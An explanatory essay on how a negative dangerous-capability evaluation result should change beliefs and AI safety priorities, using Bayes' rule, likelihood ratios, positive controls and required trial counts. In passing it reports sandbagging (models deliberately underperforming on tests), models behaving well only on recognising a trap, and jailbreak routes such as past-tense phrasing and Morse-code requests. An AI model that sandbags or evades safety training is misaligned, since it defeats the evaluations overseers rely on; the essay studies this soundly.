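# How a single negative capability finding should update AI safety research priorities

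## What is a negative capability finding, and which decisions depend on it?

A negative capability finding is a study result in which researchers find no evidence that an AI system has a feared ability, or none that it has the ability above a stated level. Examples of feared abilities include breaking into computer networks, helping an untrained person towards a biological weapon, and carrying out AI research without human help. Researchers test for such abilities with dangerous-capability evaluations, which check whether an AI system can do something that would enable severe harm. AI companies run these evaluations before they release a model, and they usually publish the results in a "system card", along with basic facts about the model's training. Government institutes and independent groups also run these evaluations.

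A model is the trained program, and a system is the model plus whatever surrounds it, such as tools, filters, and an interface. A threat model is a stated account of who would cause the harm, by what steps, and what the AI system contributes, so "model" has a different meaning there. Without a threat model, a tester cannot explain why a given task matters.

### How the tests work

The easiest test to run is a question benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of the human experts on a benchmark about solving problems in virology laboratories, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence to which over 100 experts contributed. But benchmark scores are easy to over-read. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) asks readers to name the capital of Laos, then asks again with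 four options: London, Paris, Rome or Vientiane. Picking an answer from a list is easier than producing one, and a person who wants to misuse a model rarely has the list.

In an agent task, a model uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps without help. Cybench, for example, consists of "capture-the-flag" exercises, which involve breaking into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The hardest take people days. British and American government institutes used Cybench to test new models before their release. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that helped fund Cybench, warned in an early-2025 call for proposals that it measures only a precursor of catastrophic ability. Cybench does not directly test whether a model can discover serious, previously unknown software flaws.

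In expert red-teaming, specialists play the adversary and change their approach as they learn how the model responds. A typical finding is that putting a harmful request in the past tense can get round a model's safety training. Much of a red team's work is elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, training or skilled users to bring out what a model can do. But red teams usually stop once harmful text appears, as Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) complain in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*. Nobody then learns whether a user could act on the text, or could have done as well with a search engine.

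A randomized uplift trial fills that gap. The organisers randomly assign people to work with or without an AI system and compare the two groups' performance. Uplift is how much better people perform a task with the system than with the resources they would otherwise have. Vaccaro and colleagues express it as a ratio. If 20 out of 100 people finish the task with the model and 10 out of 100 finish it with ordinary internet access, the uplift is 2. They also propose a third condition in which the model works alone, to show whether people contribute anything beyond passing on its answers. The organisers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so the task has to be a harmless stand-in. The largest trial of this kind in a working biology laboratory took place in 2025.

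### Three results that all go by the name "no evidence"

Suppose an uplift trial puts 50 people in each group, and 8 succeed with the model against 5 without it. The difference is not statistically significant, so chance alone could easily produce one as large. The measured ratio is 1.6, and its 95% confidence interval, by the usual approximation, runs from about 0.6 to about 4.6. The data are therefore consistent with a model that lowers the success rate and with one that quadruples it, though a press release might report "no evidence of uplift". Vaccaro and colleagues argue that researchers in this position should run an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect lies inside limits they set beforehand. Most of the early uplift studies had this weakness. Bengio and colleagues describe small, generally insignificant effects from small, possibly unrepresentative samples, followed by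 a later study in which models without safeguards gave substantial help on stand-in tasks.

If a red team tries 100 times and fails every time, the result is best summarized as an upper bound, which is the highest rate or effect still compatible with the data at a stated confidence. For 100 independent failures, the bound at 95% confidence is close to 3%. At that rate, an attacker who can try thousands of times would succeed many times. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that if a harm is rare enough, testers cannot feasibly do enough clean runs to certify its absence, so the assurance must come from some other kind of evidence. The measured rate also depends on the judge, since one who flags borderline answers will find a higher rate in the same model than one who lets them pass.

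A model that scores below a capability threshold may still have done rather well. A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, that triggers specified safeguards or decisions. Careful developers also leave a safety margin by setting the threshold below the level they think dangerous. A score of 58 is a negative finding if the threshold is 60 and a positive one if it is 55. A negative finding does not always reassure developers. In 2025 Anthropic found no definitive evidence that its Claude Opus 4 had reached the relevant threshold for weapons-related ability, but it could not rule out that further testing would find some. As Bengio and colleagues recount, it released the model under stricter safeguards anyway.

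### Five claims inside one headline

A reader who sees "AI gives novices no help with dangerous biology" could take it to mean any of the following:

1. The testers did not observe the ability in this test.
2. The ability is absent under the conditions of the test.
3. The ability is absent from this model.
4. Whatever ability the model has is too weak to matter in the world.
5. The ability will not appear in later models.

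Only the first is data. Each of the others needs a premise that the test did not supply.

The first claim supports the second only if the test has enough sensitivity, the probability that it detects the capability when it is present. Testers can check this with a positive control, a case known to have the capability, such as a skilled professional who ought to pass. If the professional fails too, the task was too hard or the scoring was broken, and the model's failure is uninformative. The tasks must also measure the right thing. A model's success or failure at spotting errors planted in published laboratory protocols, another example from Batalis, does not show whether it can help someone whose experiment has failed. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, reports that such weaknesses are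 common in benchmarks and audits.

The step to the third claim assumes that the testers brought out roughly everything the model could do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a case where this was false. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the examples in a test of one common class of software flaw. Another team then gave the same model better scaffolding (tools and a working procedure built around it), and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts.

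The step also assumes that the model was not "sandbagging", or deliberately underperforming in the test. Researchers have observed this behavior in experiments, and more testing may not solve the problem. If a model adopts one strategy whenever it detects a test, every result reflects that strategy. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* shows that this limits what tests can reveal, however many are run.

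The fourth claim requires a threat model that is correct and includes the routes an attacker would really take. Barnett and Thiergart point out that an ability below human level may still matter if it lets someone automate an attack on a scale that people could not manage. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a system tested under restricted access may pose different risks once someone connects it to more powerful tools or offers it to other users.

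The fourth claim can be true even when the third is false. Some experts think that equipment, regulated materials and difficult hands-on work still stand in a novice's way, however much information a model provides. Unlike a benchmark, a good uplift trial provides direct evidence on this, because it measures whether people succeed with at least some of those obstacles in place.

The fifth claim is a forecast, so it needs some reason to think progress will stop short of the dangerous level. A weaker hope is that "precursor" abilities will appear first and give developers time to react. Barnett and Thiergart doubt even this, since a single improvement in training could produce the precursor and the dangerous ability together. Open Philanthropy likewise compared capability tests to snapshots of present performance.

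These doubts add up quickly. Someone who gives each of the four premises a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all four together about 66%, or 24% if each gets 70%. The fifth claim might still be true for other reasons, but then the test would not be the reason to believe it.

### Ability and tendency

An ability is something a system can do, while a tendency, or "propensity" in the technical literature, is what it does when it has the chance. The two are easy to confuse in testing. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may give no harmful answers but still have the knowledge to give them. For this reason, *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models, scores hazardous knowledge, resistance to attack and the harmfulness of answers separately. It also covers the opposite case, a model that refuses most requests but gives usable help on the few it answers.

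When a model tested with its safeguards on shows no dangerous capability, the result mainly measures refusal rather than ability. Clever prompting can get past refusals, and if the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it up), users can remove the safeguards. Testers who want to measure ability therefore try to use a version that has had no safety training.

How much a model's tendencies matter depends on the threat. A person who misuses a model supplies the intent, so the model need only be able and willing to help. If the threat is that an AI system will act against its operators, the system's own tendencies are central, and they are much harder to measure than its capabilities. Testers sometimes set traps in which a model could misbehave while apparently unobserved. Misbehaviour in these tests is informative, but a model may behave well only because it recognised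 the trap. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, September 2026) said that there were still no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control.

### What experts think tests can rule out

There is little dispute that failing to find a harmful capability does not show that it is absent. Song and colleagues write that "current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability", and mention a model that gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, a problem nobody noticed until after the model's release. Bengio and colleagues caution that a red team's failure to find risks does not mean the risks are low, particularly if the team had limited access or resources.

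Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, go furthest, arguing that tests of behaviour can establish only lower bounds on a model's ability, so a model's failure on a test proves very little. They accept that, in principle, if testers are better than any attacker at finding dangerous uses, and attackers cannot get the model's weights, then the testers' failure to find such uses is evidence about the risk of misuse. They think current evaluations fall well short of this. Open Philanthropy was more hopeful, and wanted evaluators to aim for reliable upper bounds on what AI agents can do within a given budget.

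Ruling out a capability takes very strong evidence, though, and a weaker result can still lower the probability that the model has it. The GPT-4 Turbo case is a good reason to discount a test with light elicitation, but a weaker reason to discount one in which skilled people with good tools tried hard for weeks to elicit the capability and failed. The expert statements don't specify how large the discount should be in either case.

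### Who has to decide

AI companies, or labs, have the most immediate use for an answer. They decide whether to add or relax safeguards, release or hold back a model, and order more tests. Many have published "if-then" commitments to apply specified protections to any model that reaches a capability threshold, and a negative finding does not trigger those protections.

Funders can move grants from one threat to another, or into better tests. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call offered between $200,000 and $5 million per project, over six months to two years, so a grant can easily still be running after newer models have replaced the ones that prompted it. Individual researchers mainly control their own time. After a negative finding, they can keep working on the threat, repeat the test with stronger elicitation, or work on something else.

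These people do not all need the same claim from the list of five. A lab about to release one model can base much of its decision on the third and fourth. A funder awarding a two-year grant needs some view on the fifth, as does anyone whose safeguard has a long lead time, which is the time between deciding to build it and having it work. Any of them may also prefer to pay for another test before changing course. Whether that is sensible depends on the value of information, which is the expected gain from deciding after a further test instead of now.

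How much a lab, a funder or a researcher should change its plans after one negative result depends partly on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the capability is present divided by its probability if the capability is absent. If the test would have come out negative either way, the ratio is 1 and nobody should change their plans. When the ratio is lower, the right response also depends on what each of them stands to lose by relaxing too early, or by guarding for too long against a capability that was never there.

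## When is absence of evidence evidence of absence?

Bayes' rule turns a likelihood ratio into a change of belief. It works most simply with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that a probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4. To update, multiply:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

"Prior" means before the result and "posterior" means after it. For a negative result, the likelihood ratio is the chance that the test misses a capable model, divided by the chance that it correctly clears a harmless one:

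likelihood ratio of a negative = (1 − sensitivity) ÷ (1 − false-positive rate)

The false-positive rate is the probability that the test reports a capability that isn't there. In a decent test this rate is small, so the bottom of the fraction is close to 1 and the fraction's value depends almost entirely on the top. A negative result is therefore stronger evidence against a capability when the test would have been more likely to detect it if it were there.

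### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model can do some dangerous task, and the test has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would have the capability, and the test would miss 40 of them. The other 800 would lack it, and the test would correctly clear 760. Of the 800 negative results, 40 would therefore come from capable models, so a negative result lowers the probability that the model has the capability from 20% to 5%.

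If the sensitivity is only 30%, the test misses 140 of the 200 capable models. Of the 900 negative results, 140 are then wrong, so a negative result lowers the probability that a model is capable only from 20% to about 16%. Readers can't tell how much a negative result should change their estimate if a press release leaves out the test's sensitivity.

| Belief before the test | After a negative, sensitivity 80% | After a negative, sensitivity 30% |
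|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 5% | 16% |
| 50% | 17% | 42% |

A reader who starts at 2% and one who starts at 50% should both divide their odds by about five after the stronger test. They will still disagree about whether to worry, even if both have read the study correctly. Many arguments about a null result come from differences in what people believed beforehand.

Evaluators seldom know the sensitivity of a dangerous-capability evaluation. Bengio and colleagues report that systematic evaluations of AI agents' reliability are few and lack common standards, and that some faults may appear only in real use. To interpret a single result, though, evaluators can use their best estimate of the sensitivity. If it is equally likely to be 80% or 30%, they can use the average, 55%, and the probability that the model has the capability after a negative result is about 11%.

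### Why a negative result has to count for something

In the first version of the example, a positive result raises the probability to 80%, because 160 of the 200 models that test positive are capable. The evaluator expects a negative result 80% of the time and a positive one 20% of the time. The average of the two possible updated probabilities, weighted by those chances, is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 80% = 20%. This must equal the 20% prior, because the test divides the 200 capable models between the two results without changing how many there are.

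Mathematicians call this the law of total expectation. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007), an essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, gave it another name that is now common in AI safety. The likely outcome moves belief less than the unlikely one does, and the expected changes cancel. Here, an 80% chance of falling 15 points balances a 20% chance of rising 60.

Suppose someone would go to 80% after a positive result but stay at 20% after a negative one. Their average belief after the test would be 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 80%, or 32%. But if they expect to average 32% after the test, they should already be at 32% before it. So anyone who would be alarmed by a positive result must be at least somewhat reassured by a negative one.

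Yudkowsky illustrates the mistake with a 1631 account of witch trials by Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches. The court took fear as proof of guilt, but it also took a lack of fear as proof, since witches were thought to put on a bold front. A companion essay, *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, gives a modern case. In February 1942 Earl Warren, a California politician, told a congressional hearing that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". He took it to mean that they were waiting for the right moment.

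The same argument turns up in AI safety when people worry that a model did badly on a test because it was sandbagging. The worry is partly justified. Suppose the evaluator's 20% consists of a 15% chance that the model is capable and won't hide it, and a 5% chance that it is capable and will always hide it. Out of 1,000 models, the test misses 30 of the 150 that don't hide the capability and all 50 that do, and it clears 760 of the 800 harmless ones. A negative result therefore raises the probability of a hidden capability from 5% to 6%, but lowers the probability of any capability from 20% to under 10%. A researcher can fairly conclude that if the model is dangerous, it is probably hiding it (50 chances in 80). To conclude that the model is more likely to be dangerous than before, the researcher would have to think that capable models are more likely than harmless ones to test negative.

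People can expect a test to move someone else's beliefs in a particular direction, though not their own. *Information Validates the Prior*, an economics paper, proves that under fairly general conditions, when two people have different priors, each expects a more informative test to bring the other closer to their own prior. Suppose Anne starts at 20% and Bob at 50%. With the 80% test, Anne expects Bob to end up at about 33% on average, while Bob expects Anne to end up at about 37%. With the 30% test, Anne expects Bob to move only to about 47%. A sceptic and a worrier who are both honest about their probabilities should therefore both want the better test.

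### Where the slogan comes from

Scientists often say that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, which seems to contradict all this. The phrase's earliest known appearance in print is from 1895, in an argument about how foreign boulders had reached England. One writer doubted that a glacier had carried them, because a glacier should have left a ridge of debris at its front. The geologist Thomas Sheppard replied with the phrase, which he credited to another geologist, Dugald Bell. Two years later, Bell argued the opposite way. He concluded that the sea had never covered the land, because it would have left traces in innumerable places and geologists had found hardly any.

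Bell was right to treat the cases differently, because a vanished sea should be easy to detect. Geologists still have to make this kind of argument. Robert Stern, who studies when the movement of the Earth's plates began, takes the lack of certain rocks from between about 1.6 and 1 billion years ago as a sign that the plates were fairly still then. He points out that evidence of plate movement survives from before and after that period, so any from the period itself should have survived too. The older and younger evidence serves as a positive control, though some event peculiar to the middle period could still have destroyed the evidence from that time.

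The statisticians Altman and Bland did much to make the slogan famous in medicine with their paper *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (1995). They objected to calling a clinical trial "negative" when it had found no statistically significant difference between treatments, because most such trials were too small to detect one. One review of 71 apparently negative trials from the *New England Journal of Medicine* of 1978–79 found that only 30% had enough patients for a 90% chance of detecting a 50% difference in effectiveness. A sample from 1988 was no better.

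A trial of two treatments for bleeding veins enrolled 100 patients, although the researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800. If the difference they cared about was real, they had a 5% chance of getting a significant result. They didn't get one, and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though their data allowed for a gap of up to 20 percentage points in the cure rate. At the conventional threshold, a trial also has a 5% chance of a significant result when there is no difference. A non-significant result was therefore 95% likely in either case, so its likelihood ratio was 0.95 ÷ 0.95, or 1. By Bayes' rule, readers who knew only that the result was not significant had no reason to change their minds about whether the difference was real.

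Many small trials can also each miss a real effect. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of drugs that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack, mostly streptokinase. Only five reached significance, but all 24 together showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22%. Doctors were slow to appreciate the treatment because most of the trials had seemed to fail. Thirty years later, Halsey's *Saying 'no' with confidence* (2025) still finds biologists treating a non-significant result as proof of no effect. An ordinary significance test can provide evidence against the hypothesis of no effect but never for it. To argue for absence, researchers need other tools, such as the equivalence test or the likelihood ratio.

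So the medical complaint is about tests that had little chance of finding anything, and is compatible with Bayes' rule. Altman and Bland also suggest that anyone who hears "there is no evidence" should first ask whether there is any information at all. The phrase could describe either a model that nobody has tested or one that passed a hard test.

The philosopher Elliott Sober argues that the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is strictly false. An observation favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable, and the likelihood ratio measures how strongly. So if finding something would favour a hypothesis, failing to find it must count against that hypothesis. The slogan survives because this effect is often tiny. Sober's example is a fossil intermediate in form between two living species. Suppose the chance of finding one is 2% if the species share an ancestor and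 0.1% if they don't (the numbers are invented). Finding one would multiply the odds of common ancestry by 20, while finding none would multiply them by about 0.98, which is close enough to 1 to ignore.

Taking positive findings very seriously and giving negative ones little weight, as Barnett and Thiergart come close to doing, is coherent when a test rarely detects a capability that is present but its positive results are nearly always right. This is the best defence of the practice. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* reaches a similar result for rare harms, where a clean run has a likelihood ratio close to 1 unless it includes enough trials. But the defence requires an estimate of each test's sensitivity, so it doesn't justify ignoring negative results in general.

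Sober adds that when researchers fail to observe one thing, they have usually observed something else, and they should use the fullest description they have of it. This matters a good deal for AI evaluations because a "negative" result can be a near miss or a bad failure. Suppose a capable model passes the test 80% of the time, narrowly fails 15% of the time and fails badly 5% of the time, while for a harmless model the figures are 5%, 10% and 85%. The sensitivity and false-positive rate are the same as before, and so is the 5% probability that the model is capable given a negative result. But a bad failure lowers the probability from 20% to about 1.5%, while a near miss raises it to 27%. Someone who is more worried after a null result may therefore be reasoning correctly, if the model nearly passed and a bad failure would have reassured them. When labs publish only "threshold not reached",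 readers can't tell which kind of failure occurred.

### When the study itself may be unsound

So far the test has worked as described. But studies also go wrong in ways that their own error bars leave out, such as a bug in the scoring or a task with no bearing on the threat. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how to allow for this when an expert report puts the chance of a catastrophe very low. Call the catastrophe X, and call the claim that the report's argument is sound A. The report can supply only the probability of X if A is true. What the reader wants is:

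P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so the reader gives it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The total chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. The chance of a flaw is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 and 10 papers in every 1,000 would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and a paper can contain a serious error without being retracted.

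Their main case is the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. One safety analysis used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk from an exotic form of matter below two in a billion per year. With a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step, the chance of an error somewhere is about 0.3%, far larger than the risk the argument was meant to establish. No human argument is reliable enough to support a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, yet according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities that low for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider.

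The same reasoning applies to the evaluator's test. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the test is dead, meaning that it could not detect anything in any model. Of the 200 capable models, 40 are given a dead test and a working test misses another 32, which makes 72 misses. Of the 800 harmless models, 768 test negative. The probability that a model is capable after a negative result is therefore 72 in 840, or about 9%. Using the formula directly gives 8%, which is an 80% weight on the 5% from a working test plus a 20% weight on the evaluator's original 20%. This is slightly too low because a dead test always comes out negative, so a negative result raises the chance that the test is dead from 20% to about 24%.

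A 20% chance that the test could not detect the capability may be too low for a quick benchmark run with little elicitation, given how far GPT-4 Turbo's score rose once it had better tools. Song and colleagues write that developers and users often discover unexpected capabilities only after a system is in use. The figure should be lower for a long trial with a positive control.

Allowing for a dead test raises the evaluator's probability that the model is capable from 5% to 9%, a much smaller correction than the thousandfold one in the catastrophe example. Ord and colleagues note that the correction matters most when the claimed probability is very low. The chance of a dead test also limits how much a better test can reassure the evaluator. Even if the test caught every capable model when it worked, the probability would still be about 5%, all of it from the chance that the test was dead.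 Checking whether the test works is then more useful than making it more sensitive. A positive control is a partial check, because a human expert passing the test doesn't show that it would catch a sandbagging model.

A second test helps most if it would fail for different reasons from the first. Suppose the evaluator runs two tests, each with a 20% chance of being dead, and both come out negative. If the flaws are independent, the probability falls to about 3.4%. If the tests share a flaw, so that both are dead or neither is, it falls only to 5.9%. Ord and colleagues praise a later collider study for combining arguments in a similar way: black holes would decay, any that didn't would probably be harmless for another reason, and if both arguments failed, dense stars would already have shown the damage.

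An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, the designers had the right theory, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they expected. In a capability evaluation, the theory corresponds roughly to the threat model, the model to the choice of tasks and elicitation, and the calculations to the scoring. Rerunning the same benchmark checks only the scoring.

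Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, a flawed study could overstate a danger as easily as understate it, but they reply that a claimed probability close to zero has almost no room to fall. For less extreme probabilities, doubt about a study moves the reader's estimate back towards the prior. The evaluator's estimate rises from 5% to 9% because the prior was 20%, and the same doubt would raise the estimate much less for a reader whose prior was 2%.

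### Failures that leave nobody to report them

Physicists in the collider debate had argued that the machines were safe because cosmic rays have struck the Earth for billions of years, at energies higher than any collider's, without destroying it. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom objected that if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to notice. Observers will always find that their own planet has survived, however dangerous the universe is. This is an observation selection effect, in which the process that produces the evidence also determines who is around to see it.

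*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) uses a numerical example to show how survival can bias the historical record. Suppose that over some long period there is a 50% chance of a giant volcanic eruption, and that humans have a 10% chance of surviving one. Among 1,000 such worlds, 500 have an eruption, and people survive in 50 of those, as well as in the 500 worlds without one. Of the 550 worlds where people survive, only 50, or 9%, have an eruption in their past. The real risk was 50%, five and a half times as high. The paper concludes that for events nobody could survive, risk estimates based on the historical record deserve no confidence.

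*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) argues that the case for an anthropic shadow overlooks half of the evidence. People are more likely to exist in worlds where eruptions are rare, so their existence is a sign that eruptions are rare. Thomas shows that this effect and the shadow cancel out, and that over a long enough record the observed frequency is a fair guide to the true one. Suppose someone flips a coin many times to learn how often it lands heads, and a dog that may bark at each head stays silent throughout. Once they have counted the heads, the silence is no further evidence about the coin's bias, because the probability of silence depends on the number of heads and not on the bias. In this analogy, each head is an eruption and a bark would mean that the eruption was fatal. The argument depends on whether survivors may treat their own existence as something that could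 have gone otherwise, and Thomas makes a good case that they may. If so, the gap that Tegmark and Bostrom found in the collider argument was much less serious than it looked, although Ord and colleagues present it as a proven flaw.

More ordinary selection effects don't cancel out so neatly. Thomas compares two anglers whose nets have six-inch holes and who catch no small fish. The first has an ordinary coarse net and learns nothing about whether the pond contains small fish. The second knows the net was designed to catch every fish in the pond, and can infer that there are no small ones. They can draw different conclusions from the same catch because they know different things about why their nets have holes that size.

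Readers of capability findings likewise need to know how results reach them. Suppose labs run the evaluator's test on 1,000 models and publish all 800 negatives but only half of the 200 positives. Someone who counts published results will think 11% of models test positive, when the true figure is 20%. A model with a published negative has a 5% chance of having the capability, the same as if labs published everything. But if a lab is known to have tested a model and has published nothing, the chance for that model is 80%.

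## How much testing must stand behind a clean result?

An evaluator who runs a test many times and sees no harmful output can calculate the highest harm rate that is still plausible. Suppose a model produces a harmful output with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

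(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound on p is about 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in a 1983 paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever a journal reports a complication rate of zero, and recommended it for more than 30 patients. At 30 patients, the rule gives 10% and the exact bound is 9.5%.

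The same calculation works for prompts. AdvBench, a widely cited public set, has 520 harmful requests. If a model gives no harmful answer to any of them, the upper bound on its harm rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174. A clean run of 2,100 prompts lowers the bound to 0.14%, or one in 701.

The 95% means that if the rate were as high as 0.57%, a clean run would happen only 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the rate is below the bound. Calculating that probability requires a prior, and with no events in the data, the choice of prior matters a good deal. After 520 clean prompts, two standard priors designed to assume as little as possible give average harm rates of 0.19% and 0.10%.

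*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* advises putting what is known into the prior, and warns that using the 95% upper bound as a cautious estimate can lead to bad decisions later. Suppose a funder compares two threats, one with 520 clean trials and one with 30. The upper bounds are 0.57% and 9.5%. A funder who treats these as estimates will think the second threat is about 17 times as serious, when the only known difference is that it has been tested less.

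### How far a clean run should move beliefs

An upper bound shows which rates are still plausible, but to update a belief by Bayes' rule the evaluator needs a likelihood ratio, and so needs two hypotheses to compare. Bandana Kaur of APIsec Research Labs, in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares a model that has some elevated harm rate p with a safer one that has half that rate, since a halving is what developers' safety reports most often claim. The likelihood ratio of a clean run is then:

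((1 − p) ÷ (1 − p/2))ⁿ

With 520 prompts and an elevated rate of 1%, the riskier model would produce about five harmful outputs on average. It would come out clean only 0.5% of the time, compared with 7.4% for the safer model. A clean run therefore lowers the odds that the tested model is the riskier one by a factor of about 14. If the elevated rate is 0.01%, both models will almost certainly come out clean, so a clean result hardly distinguishes them.

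| Elevated harm rate | Riskier model comes out clean | Safer model comes out clean | Likelihood ratio of a clean run | Likelihood ratio of exactly one harmful output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 7.4% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.1% | 59% | 77% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 97% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

As harmful outputs get rarer, the likelihood ratio of a clean run approaches 1, while the ratio for a single harmful output approaches 2. For 520 prompts, the two results are equally strong evidence at an elevated rate of about 0.13%. A single harmful output is stronger evidence than a clean run below that rate, and the reverse is true above it. The rate at which they are equal is inversely proportional to the number of prompts, so with 100,000 prompts it is about 0.0007%.

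Kaur uses this to answer critics who think safety benchmarks are nearly worthless, and points out that at a 1% rate a clean run provides 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure. But in that case both results favour the safer model. The riskier one should have produced about five failures, so even a single failure is reassuring. The comparison also concerns how often a model does harm, not whether it can produce a dangerous output at all. One reproducible failure nearly settles whether it can, multiplying the odds by about 20 if the chance of a false positive is 5%. Most dangerous-capability evaluations test ability, so the crossing point is more useful for tests of how reliably a model refuses.

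### What different sample sizes can support

Kaur turns the formula around to find how many clean trials a developer needs before making a given claim:

| Claim | Harm rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The harm rate is below a calculated upper bound | any number | any number | any number | any number |
| The odds of the riskier model have halved | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
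| A model with this harm rate had less than a 5% chance of a clean run | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds of the riskier model have fallen tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds of the riskier model have fallen a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 items, which is enough to support every claim in the table at a harm rate of 1%. At 0.1%, it supports only the upper bound and a halving of the odds, and for rarer harms only the upper bound. Kaur takes 100,000 trials as a practical limit, and at a rate of 0.001% even a halving of the odds is out of reach.

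Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and that the basic result dates from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The harm rates are assumptions, because developers have published few real ones, and Kaur doesn't claim that any particular weapons-related harm is as rare as 0.001%. The formula also requires the trials to be roughly independent. A reader can use the table to check whether a developer ran enough trials for a given claim, but has to get the harm rate from another source.

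The number of trials needed also depends on which harm rates are compared. A developer needs 138 clean trials to halve the odds that the harm rate is 1% rather than 0.5%, but only 69 if the alternative is a model that never does harm.

### How the cost of a mistake sets the standard of evidence

How strong the evidence should be depends on the costs of the two possible errors, which are releasing a dangerous model and delaying a safe one. A developer that wants to minimise expected cost should release the model if

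P(dangerous) × cost of a wrong release ≤ P(safe) × cost of a needless delay

Rearranging, the odds that the model is dangerous must be no higher than 1 ÷ L, where L is the cost of a wrong release divided by the cost of a needless delay. Those are the odds after the test, so they equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The clean run must therefore have a likelihood ratio of at most:

1 ÷ (L × prior odds)

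Suppose a regulator thinks a wrong release is 100 times as bad as a delay, and starts at even odds that the model is dangerous. To justify release, the likelihood ratio must be 0.01 or lower. Reaching that takes 915 clean trials if a dangerous model's harm rate is 1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

A less worried regulator, who starts with a 20% chance that the model is dangerous, needs 639 trials at the 1% rate. One who starts at even odds but thinks a wrong release is 10,000 times as bad as a delay needs about 1,830, only twice as many as if it were 100 times as bad. The required number of trials grows logarithmically with the prior odds and with how many times worse a wrong release is than a delay, but it is inversely proportional to the harm rate. People who disagree about how much testing is enough should therefore focus less on exactly how bad the catastrophe would be and more on how rare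 a failure the test has to detect.

The calculation assumes that a wrong release does the same damage at every harm rate. That makes sense if a determined attacker can keep trying and needs only one success. If the damage is instead proportional to the number of harmful outputs, a model with a 0.01% rate does a hundredth of the damage of one with a 1% rate. The cost ratio then falls from 100 to 1, and a regulator at even odds needs no trials instead of 92,097. Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on the threat model.

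### Why a positive control is worth more than extra prompts

All these figures hold only if the test can detect the harm when it happens. In an example from *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026), changing only the rule for extracting the final answer from a model's text moved its score on a set of maths problems from 23% to 57%, though the text was identical. Adding thousands of problems under the worse rule would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

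A positive control would expose such a fault quickly. If an evaluator runs the test ten times on a model known to have the capability, and the test detects it every time, then by the same reasoning as the rule of three, the test's sensitivity is at least 74%, at 95% confidence. By contrast, adding ten prompts to a clean run of 520 only lowers the upper bound from 0.57% to 0.56%.

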